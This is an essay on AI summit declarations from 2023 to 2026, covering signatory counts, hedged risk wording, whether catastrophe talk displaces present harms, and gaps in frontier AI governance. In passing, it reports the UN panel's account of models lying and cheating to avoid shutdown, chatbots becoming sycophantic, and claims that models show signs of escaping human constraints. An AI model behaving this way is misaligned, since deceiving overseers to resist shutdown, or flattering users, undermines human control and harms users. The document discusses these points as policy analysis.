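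Sources differ on the number of countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, gives 22. The launch page lists 22 names, but one is the president of the European Commission and two are leaders of Finland, which leaves 20 countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries.

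President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Governments signed it, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

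The November signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, "including loss of control". At Bletchley, the phrase "loss of control" had appeared only in the British chair's statement. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models, even during training.

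Some of the promises are heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on acceptable risk.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and invites further endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The French and Dutch versions also include verification, which the Canadian version omits, among the things that need urgent results. The one-word difference is limited evidence, but the declaration gained three countries without becoming milder.

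### What the counts can show

As defenders of cautious wording would expect, the four texts that describe a grave risk have fewer endorsers (between 9 and 29) than the two that don't (about 60 and 89).

None of the governments that the British hosts invited to Bletchley refused to sign because the text used the word "catastrophic". The Paris and New Delhi texts were put to larger groups of governments, but no known draft of either contained a similar sentence.

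Støre recruited other leaders to the Call for Control by text message, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. He said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." A list compiled this way mostly identifies leaders who already agreed. It can't show how many governments would have signed or refused after months of ordinary diplomacy.

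Comparing the same governments across texts removes part of the problem. Of the 28 countries that accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye appear in the list of New Delhi endorsers published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. Türkiye's foreign minister signed the more demanding Call for Control seven months after New Delhi, so his government was probably not waiting for milder wording.

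The New Delhi declaration was broader because of the 61 other countries on its list. Twenty-one of them belong to the EU, which had endorsed the Bletchley text in its own name. Norway, Iceland and Kazakhstan later signed the Call for Control. That leaves 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, that might have refused a sentence about catastrophic harm. The mild wording therefore added at most 37 countries, raising the total from 50 to 87, and may have added none.

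These figures are rough because some EU members might not have accepted every word the EU endorsed on their behalf, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control agreed to the phrase "serious" risks, not "catastrophic" ones. The number of doubtful countries could therefore be higher than 37.

How much those signatures matter depends on the text's purpose. None of the 37 countries is a leading developer of frontier AI, so their absence would have made little difference to a text meant to restrain developers. It would have mattered a great deal to a body that wants authority with nearly all states, as Oweke says the UN does.

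It is also unclear whether the mild wording on risk attracted signatories to the New Delhi declaration. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text. The signatories "take note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI, a voluntary network of scientific institutions and voluntary principles on retraining workers. A government could endorse all this without changing anything it was doing. Russia and Ukraine endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Rivals like these may have agreed because the declaration required nothing of them. If so, they might also have accepted a sentence on catastrophic risk, provided it imposed no duty.

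### The refusals in Paris

The Paris statement of February 2025 is the best test of the claim that broad agreement required softer wording. It left out catastrophic risk, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both accepted stronger wording at Bletchley, refused to sign it.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". By that account, the statement was too weak on security for Britain to sign. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer about governance and no firmer about security, so it may also have had other reasons for not signing the earlier statement. Some commentators suspected that Britain was following the United States, which Downing Street denied. In November 2026,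 under a new prime minister, Britain signed a declaration that the United States had not signed.

Vice-President J.D. Vance gave the clearest statement of American objections in his speech to the Paris summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. He objected mainly to regulation and to the politics that the Trump administration associates with words like "inclusive" and "sustainable", both in the statement's title. The French hosts may have made the text harder for that administration to accept by changing the subject from catastrophe to inclusion.

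If the Times was right that Washington had insisted on leaving out existential risk, that is the most direct evidence that a major power objected to strong wording. But it also means that the organisers weakened the text to win wider support and still didn't get Washington's signature.

The American position looks more consistent if the United States was objecting to international rules. The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained almost none. During the week of the Call for Control, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. The Call's signatories described the danger in milder terms than the governments at Bletchley had, but they proposed mandatory tests and a new institution. An administration opposed to international rules would probably have refused to sign even if the signatories had deleted the word "serious".

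China is a better example for defenders of cautious wording. It took part in the Seoul summit but did not join the ministers' statement. The statement's description of severe risks may have put China off. But China may instead have objected to the promise to work on thresholds, in which case softer wording about the danger would not have won its signature.

Across the six texts, the strength of the warning is not a very good guide to which signatures are missing. The United States signed the text with the strongest warning and refused to sign one with no warning. Six texts are too few to separate the effect of wording from everything else that changed. Joe Biden was president when the United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, and Trump was president for the other four texts. The hosts also differed in what they wanted from a declaration, and AI became much more capable.

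### What Washington and Beijing would accept in late 2026

After Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

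The two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. In debates about catastrophic risk, superintelligence usually means a future system far more capable than people. But Trump prefers the term as a more flattering name for AI in general, so its use here doesn't show that either government expects or fears such a system.

The outcome is weak evidence of whether Trump would have signed a stronger warning. Xi's remarks are more useful. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he said at the summit that governments could ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". Three days earlier, the Call for Control had stated that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". That sentence can hardly be why China is missing from the Call's list. China's absence may have more to do with outside evaluators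 and verification, or with how Støre chose whom to text.

Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to an Al Jazeera report republished as ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides "have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe", but that their belief in AI's competitive value made aggressive joint action very difficult.

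The proposed cooperation became a little more specific in November. Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi again, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This overlaps with the Call for Control, though sharing methods does not oblige anyone to run a test. Bessent had also taken part in Macron's meeting the day before that speech, but the United States did not sign the declaration.

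After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced what sounded like a firmer commitment. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement, though Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the two sides accepted.

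Chinese domestic debate also provides evidence. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

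A drafter in late 2026 had good reason to think China would accept a frank description of the danger. The Chinese Communist Party would be unlikely to print the essay's warning in its journal Qiushi if it thought the subject unfit for serious officials, and China had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potential catastrophic harm. But the essay was not a negotiating position, and a government can discuss a danger at home while resisting foreign inspection of its companies. The prospects of acceptance were worse in Washington, where Trump had embraced talks about risk but not international control.

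### Depth and breadth in treaties

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in treaties. In an influential 1996 paper, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how much it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that states usually obey treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that many of those treaties were shallow, so states could easily comply by doing what they already intended to do. A deep agreement gives a state more to gain by cheating, so the other members need a stronger threat of punishment to deter it.

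If an agreement sets one standard for everyone, making that standard stricter can mean fewer governments sign. Suppose five governments are considering a treaty that requires extra safety audits of AI companies. The most reluctant would accept at most one audit a year, and the others at most two, four, six and eight. Each government signs only if the common requirement is within its limit.

| Audits required of each member | Governments that sign | Total audits |
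|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

Universal membership produces only five audits, because the most reluctant government sets the standard. A stricter treaty with two or three members produces 12. But if the treaty becomes too strict, it loses more audits by losing members than it gains from the extra strictness.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises only when all members must adopt the same policy. If each of the five governments can promise as many audits as it is willing to accept, all of them sign and the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 21. Letting governments make different promises works less well when one will act only if its rival does the same. For example, the United States might refuse to limit its most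 advanced models unless China accepted an equal limit, and then allowing different promises would not help.

Applying this theory to summit declarations requires care because a sentence about risk does not require states to do anything. It has almost no depth in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors. Including the word "catastrophic" should therefore deter few governments from signing, unless they expect others to use the word later to demand action. A drafter could ease that worry by stating that the sentence creates no obligation.

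Gilligan's result also suggests that governments could combine mild and strong wording by agreeing on a common text and attaching a stronger statement for those willing to sign it. Britain did something similar at Bletchley by issuing its own chair's statement. At the 2025 Paris summit, it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity while refusing to sign the main text. The November 2026 declaration assigns some promises to policymakers and others to developers. Since hosts can do this, wanting many signatures does not by itself justify leaving catastrophic risk out of everything governments publish at a summit.

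An annex with 30 signatories attached to a declaration with 89 would make disagreement obvious, and some hosts care more about looking united than about the text. A reluctant government might also threaten to leave if the annex went ahead.

### Coverage without the two largest powers

Counting signatures gives Iceland the same weight as the United States, which makes little sense for frontier AI. Companies train and run their largest models on clusters of linked computers. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A text that neither country signs covers at most about 10% of this computing power.

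Suppose the danger is proportional to computing power. If a text covers a share *c* of all computing power and removes a share *e* of the danger from each unit it covers, it removes a share *c* × *e* of the total danger. The last column of the table shows how much more danger a text must remove per unit covered to match one that everyone joins.

| Who joins | Share covered (*c*) | Effect needed per unit, compared with a universal text |
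|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1 time |
| Everyone except China | 85% | 1.2 times |
| Everyone except the US | 25% | 4 times |
| Everyone except both | 10% | 10 times |

If a text without Washington and Beijing covered only 10% of the danger, it would have to remove 20% of that share to match a universal text that removed 2% of the total. It could not match a universal text that removed more than 10%, even if it removed all the danger it covered. This is the best argument for accepting milder wording to keep both powers involved, provided the milder text still has some effect.

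A text that changes no one's behaviour does less good than a modest rule adopted by a small coalition, however many countries sign it. The New Delhi declaration's coverage is close to 100%, but its direct effect on catastrophic risk is probably close to zero. The nine countries in the November 2026 declaration would need only a small success to do better.

The example also leaves out several things. Danger is not really proportional to computing power. Someone could misuse a downloaded model on hardware far too small to rank among the 500 largest clusters, and one badly controlled model in a large cluster could be more dangerous than thousands of ordinary ones. A rule can also affect companies in countries that haven't adopted it, since American companies must follow European law to sell their models in Europe.

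Companies can also make commitments when their governments don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the November declaration, so it covers some of the American computing power counted as uncovered in the table. Their participation has some value, but less than an American law would, because Google and Meta did not sign and no authority can make the signatories honor their commitments.

The comparison's largest omission is that countries can join later. Suppose a mild universal text reduces the danger by one unit a year, and a stronger text would reduce it by five if it covered all computing power. Without the two powers, the stronger text covers 10% and achieves 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units a year. Over ten years that is 5 units, compared with 10 for the mild text. If the United States joined after three years, coverage would rise to 85% and the annual reduction to 4.25 units. The ten-year total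 would then be 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 4.25 = 31.25, about three times that of the mild text.

On these invented numbers, the two texts are equally good on average if there is a 19% chance that the United States would join after three years. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A government may be less willing to join a text it had no part in writing, and negotiations to bring it in could weaken a strong text.

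In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that an organisation can achieve deeper cooperation if it begins with the states most eager to cooperate and admits others gradually than if it includes everyone from the start. Defenders of mild texts hope instead that governments will join a shallow agreement and deepen it later. That has not yet happened at the AI summits. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsers grew from 29 to 89, while the warning about catastrophic harm disappeared.

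## Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

Defenders of the milder texts also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. This could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that officials spend less time and money on them, or that people blame machines for harms that companies cause. These are separate claims, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

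All three are claims about cause and effect, which timing alone cannot prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the distraction argument. For example, talk of extinction coincided with a rush of investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

### Public concern

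*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test, three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening sentences, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading differed in subject but not in tone.

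In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In June, another 4,800 Americans rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

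| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

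A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. If none of them were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant after the adjustment. So reading about extinction may make people slightly more worried about AI in general. The one decrease was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact. This is the best evidence for displacement in the experiments, and it only just missed the usual threshold for significance.

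The drop did not reappear in the third study, a month later. Working back from that study's published *p*-value gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in May. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points. If existential headlines reduce concern about present harms, the effect is probably small.

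The experiments can't show whether talk of catastrophe draws a ministry's attention away from present harms. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas an official who spends an hour on one has an hour less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also measured people's reactions right after they read a few headlines, not after months of news. By 2024 the control group had probably seen many stories about AI and extinction too, so the experiments could have missed an effect that had already happened.

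Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments independently. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They questioned Americans before and after having them read several pages about AI. The 97 people who read articles about AI's gravest dangers had a worse opinion of its effect on society afterwards, and less faith in safety testing. This fits the idea that warnings make people warier of AI in general. But Hou and colleagues did not ask separately about immediate harms, so they did not test whether talk of catastrophe displaces concern about those harms.

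Research on campaigning and news coverage gives little support to the idea that catastrophe dominates public attention. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. The think tank concludes that campaigners could use everyday concerns to build support for rules on AI risks in general. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that news coverage focuses more than academic research does on tangible harms to society, such as misinformation and damage to the economy or the environment. That doesn't contradict Sinha's complaint about September 2026, since one subject can take over the news for a month without dominating it for years.

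### Space on official agendas

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. They called the summit a "closed door event", overly focused on speculation about remote existential risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They wanted governments to deal with algorithms that fire people, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

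The letter complains about the summit's subject and its guest list. The signatories thought the people most affected by AI had been shut out while the companies building it helped to shape the rules. A host could address the complaint about the guest list and still discuss catastrophic risk by inviting unions and human rights groups to take part. The signatories also wrote that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, so they did not see the two as competing in every respect.

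The critics had a point about the summit's agenda, since three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government chose this emphasis deliberately, saying that other international processes and national laws were better suited to issues such as bias and misinformation. This division of labour was reasonable only if those other processes were effective.

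The effect on funding is harder to trace. On the day the summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it aimed at present harms. It is unclear whether they would have given more or less if nobody had been talking about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It also treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

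The consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue of July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to make capacity-building their top priority for the agenda, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI.

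The consultation shows demand for work on safety, but not how much of that demand concerned catastrophe. The questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its submission, let respondents choose up to four themes from a list. One was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and human rights was a separate option. Someone could choose the safety theme because they worried about chatbots that harm teenagers or about engineered pandemics. People who send submissions to the UN are also not a random sample of the public.

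Talk of catastrophe does not seem to have been the main thing drawing governments' attention away from present harms. Most developing countries had practical reasons to put access and skills first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue had sessions on opportunities, the divide between countries, safety and human rights. One critic, in Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, objected that the organisers had placed opportunities and capacity ahead of both safety and human rights. On this view, fears of catastrophe and fears of discrimination were both losing attention to opportunities and capacity.

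### What present harms gained in New Delhi

If talk of catastrophe had been displacing present harms, one would expect those harms to receive more attention once such talk was dropped. The New Delhi declaration is a good test because it left out catastrophic risk altogether.

The summit declaration did very little about present harms. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives. Even the principles on retraining workers, which concern a harm that many people already fear, obliged nobody to act. The declaration also set no target for reducing discrimination, fraud or sexual deepfakes.

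Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, which had both signed the 2023 letter, criticised the voluntary promises made in New Delhi. AI Now's *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) says the promises were mostly about adopting AI, and Amnesty's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) says the discussion of rights lacked strong involvement from civil society. *India AI Summit*, by IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, criticises the agenda for not examining how AI distributes risks and benefits unfairly. These groups had objected to the focus on existential risk at Bletchley or shared the concerns of those who did, but removing that focus had not given them what they wanted.

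Much of the attention went to investment instead. According to NewsX, India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments during the event.

One summit is not enough evidence to settle whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms. India's government had its own priorities, and the declaration might have been equally weak on present harms if it had also mentioned catastrophe. Still, the result undermines the claim that leaving out catastrophe is enough to produce firmer promises on other subjects, though it doesn't rule out that Bletchley's agenda displaced some work on present harms.

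The G7 had more success by addressing one present harm in a separate text. At the June 2026 summit in Évian, France, its leaders adopted a declaration on a safer digital space for minors. According to Tanner and colleagues, they committed to age-appropriate systems and to coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The leaders also had lunch with the heads of frontier AI companies and discussed sharing information about incidents. Governments agree unusually easily on protecting children, so the same approach might fail for surveillance or predictive policing, which governments themselves use.

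### Who gets the blame

A different worry is that warnings about dangerous machines excuse the machines' makers from responsibility. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made this criticism of the UN's scientific panel two weeks after its preliminary report came out. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio traces the problem to changes in official definitions of AI.

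| Definition | Objectives | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The panel defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", a machine that seems to have no makers. For example, the panel wrote that chatbots had "developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter and agree with users. He replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training the chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then released them. He also objects to the panel's description of models "lying and cheating" to avoid being shut down, because developers had set up the situations in which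 this happened.

He thinks this language affects policy. A regulator who reads that AI is biased or deceptive learns only that something is wrong with the machine. If the text instead attributed the problem to the training data, the behaviour developers rewarded or the design of the product, the regulator would know what to change and who could change it. He takes climate science as his model, because its official assessments repeatedly attribute global warming to human activity.

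This is partly right as a criticism of the panel's wording, because a writer can easily say that a chatbot "developed" a fault without mentioning the company that trained it. But "erases" is too strong. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the panel calls design and deployment decisions the "primary drivers of harm". Bradley McNeil, writing in Tech Policy Press, credits the panel with confronting the political economy of AI more directly than earlier UN documents had. According to eTrade for all, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the direction of AI.

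Salvaggio's argument also doesn't show that fears about loss of control are mistaken, because people can make things they cannot control. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program he had written, and it copied itself across the internet much faster than he had intended. He could not stop it, but a court still convicted him later.

His own example of sycophancy, which he calls a by-product of a business model built on keeping users engaged, can be used against him. If companies reward answers that people like and get flattery that harms some of them, they have trained a system towards something other than what its users need. That is a mild version of the problem that worries researchers who study loss of control. Companies are responsible for it but may still find it hard to fix.

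Hou and colleagues tested whether human-like language changes whom people blame. They gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without such language. For instance, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered cases in which AI had caused harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility.

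The wording made little or no difference to the rankings. The articles about AI's most serious dangers also didn't noticeably change how much responsibility the other 97 participants assigned to users or developers. The evidence that developers' ranking stayed the same was only moderate, as the data fit "no change" about three times as well as they fit a change.

These results count against the idea that a single alarming text makes the public excuse companies. They are less relevant to Salvaggio's main concern, how officials will write rules after years of reading such definitions. The EU AI Act is a better guide to that. Its definition also omits human-defined objectives, but other articles impose duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, so leaving people out of a definition does little damage if the rest of the text makes clear who must do what.

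Drafters can also name the danger and the responsible party in one sentence, for example by writing that companies are deploying agents they cannot reliably control. This accusation is stronger than anything in the summit declarations, and companies would probably like it less than a warning about AI in general.

### Room for both in one text

The UN panel was able to cover both documented harms and possible catastrophe, which its executive summary discusses in adjacent paragraphs. Tanner and colleagues note that, in the full report, the panel linked sycophantic chatbots to severe mental health harms and also found that reliable methods of controlling AI agents lagged behind what the agents could do.

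Civil society participants at an event described by the Global Network Initiative thought the panel had led with opportunities and said too little about bias and harms in particular contexts. They objected to the prominence of benefits rather than of catastrophe.

Covering present harms and catastrophic risks in one text can also blur the distinction between them. Salvaggio quotes the panel listing bias, deception, sycophancy and loss of control together as "prominent risks". A reader cannot tell from that list which are already harming people and which could one day kill millions. Discussing the two in separate paragraphs avoids this problem.

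An expert panel's report is longer than a summit declaration and no delegation can veto it, so it does not prove that governments could agree on the same combination. But governments had already done so at Bletchley, where the declaration listed concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy and also included a paragraph on frontier risk. Civil society groups have since proposed red lines to the UN that cover both mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), the five coalitions behind that proposal also applied precaution to environmental damage and human rights.

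The two causes still compete for experts and summit time. An expert on biological weapons cannot also investigate biased hiring software, and a two-day summit has room for only so many sessions. It is much easier to fit an extra paragraph into a declaration. The crowding-out argument is therefore a better reason to change a summit's programme than to delete a sentence about catastrophe from its final text.

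## Whether the wording left frontier risk without rules

Critics say the texts' cautious wording helped leave the most advanced AI without international rules. The gap exists, but it is hard to show that the wording caused it, because a government that doesn't want rules has little reason to sign a strong warning either.

A descriptive sentence describes how dangerous something is, like the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about catastrophic harm. An operative sentence gives somebody a task, a power or a deadline. Governments need operative sentences to create a rule, but most of the argument about hedging concerns descriptive ones. The question is whether milder descriptions led governments to agree to weaker tasks.

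### What exists in late 2026

No treaty sets limits for frontier models. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no threshold for dangerous capabilities. The table covers the main parts one would expect in a full international system.

| Element | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding global rules for developers | None |
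| Agreed risk thresholds | None; some companies set their own |
| Inspections of developers or data centres | None |
| Common safety tests | Government institutes share methods; nine countries have promised a common framework |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary reports on company practices; a planned US–China channel |
| Emergency procedure | None |
| Scientific assessment | The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report |

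Even the November 2026 signatories did not create an emergency procedure. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, they commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that governments fill the gap with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. National institutes would first test frontier models and form a network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at the AI summits, and the new agency would monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips.

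Governments have at least partly taken the first two steps, but progress stopped at the step that depended on the summits. Belfield expected the process to take years or decades, so the lack of an agency after two years doesn't prove anything went wrong. He also thought enforcement would be practical, because few companies can afford the largest training runs and some stages of chip production involve only one to three firms.

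The two UN bodies created by resolution 79/325 cannot fill the gap, because their present mandates do not allow them to make rules, order tests or inspect companies. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise that work. The Global Dialogue lets governments and others exchange views. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

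The UN Security Council, which met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. According to Zeff and colleagues, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. Both that body and the institution suggested in the Call for Control remain proposals.

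### The Seoul threshold promise

The Seoul ministers came closest to giving governments a concrete task on frontier risk. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They undertook only to try to produce proposals, which no government would have to adopt. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, used firmer wording in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds".

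Work on thresholds did begin. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), a group that included OECD staff, asked experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them, but there was no general agreement on how to set them.

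| Type of threshold | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | No reliable way to estimate them |
| Capability | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Tests of models have serious limitations |
| Training compute | Computation used to train a model | Easy to measure, but a poor guide to risk |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | No universally accepted definition |

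The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants doubted that they were. Technical difficulty is therefore a third possible reason for the gap, alongside wording and interests.

On 7 February 2025, three days before leaders met in Paris, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a session on AI risk thresholds. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office, along with specialists in nuclear safety and aviation. American aviation rules cap the probability of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants doubted anyone could set such a figure for AI, because the systems are new and have so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

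Technical difficulty explains why governments had no precise figures by the deadline, but not why the Paris statement did not mention the task. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* had asked countries to begin by agreeing that international thresholds were needed. They could have done that without solving the measurement problem, and they could have added a sentence extending the deadline.

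This is the best argument that wording had an effect. If the Paris statement had set a new deadline, someone would have had to report progress in New Delhi. But officials already knew about the promise. Ministers from 27 countries had made it, and 25 of those countries later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention thresholds. Those governments could have raised the subject again.

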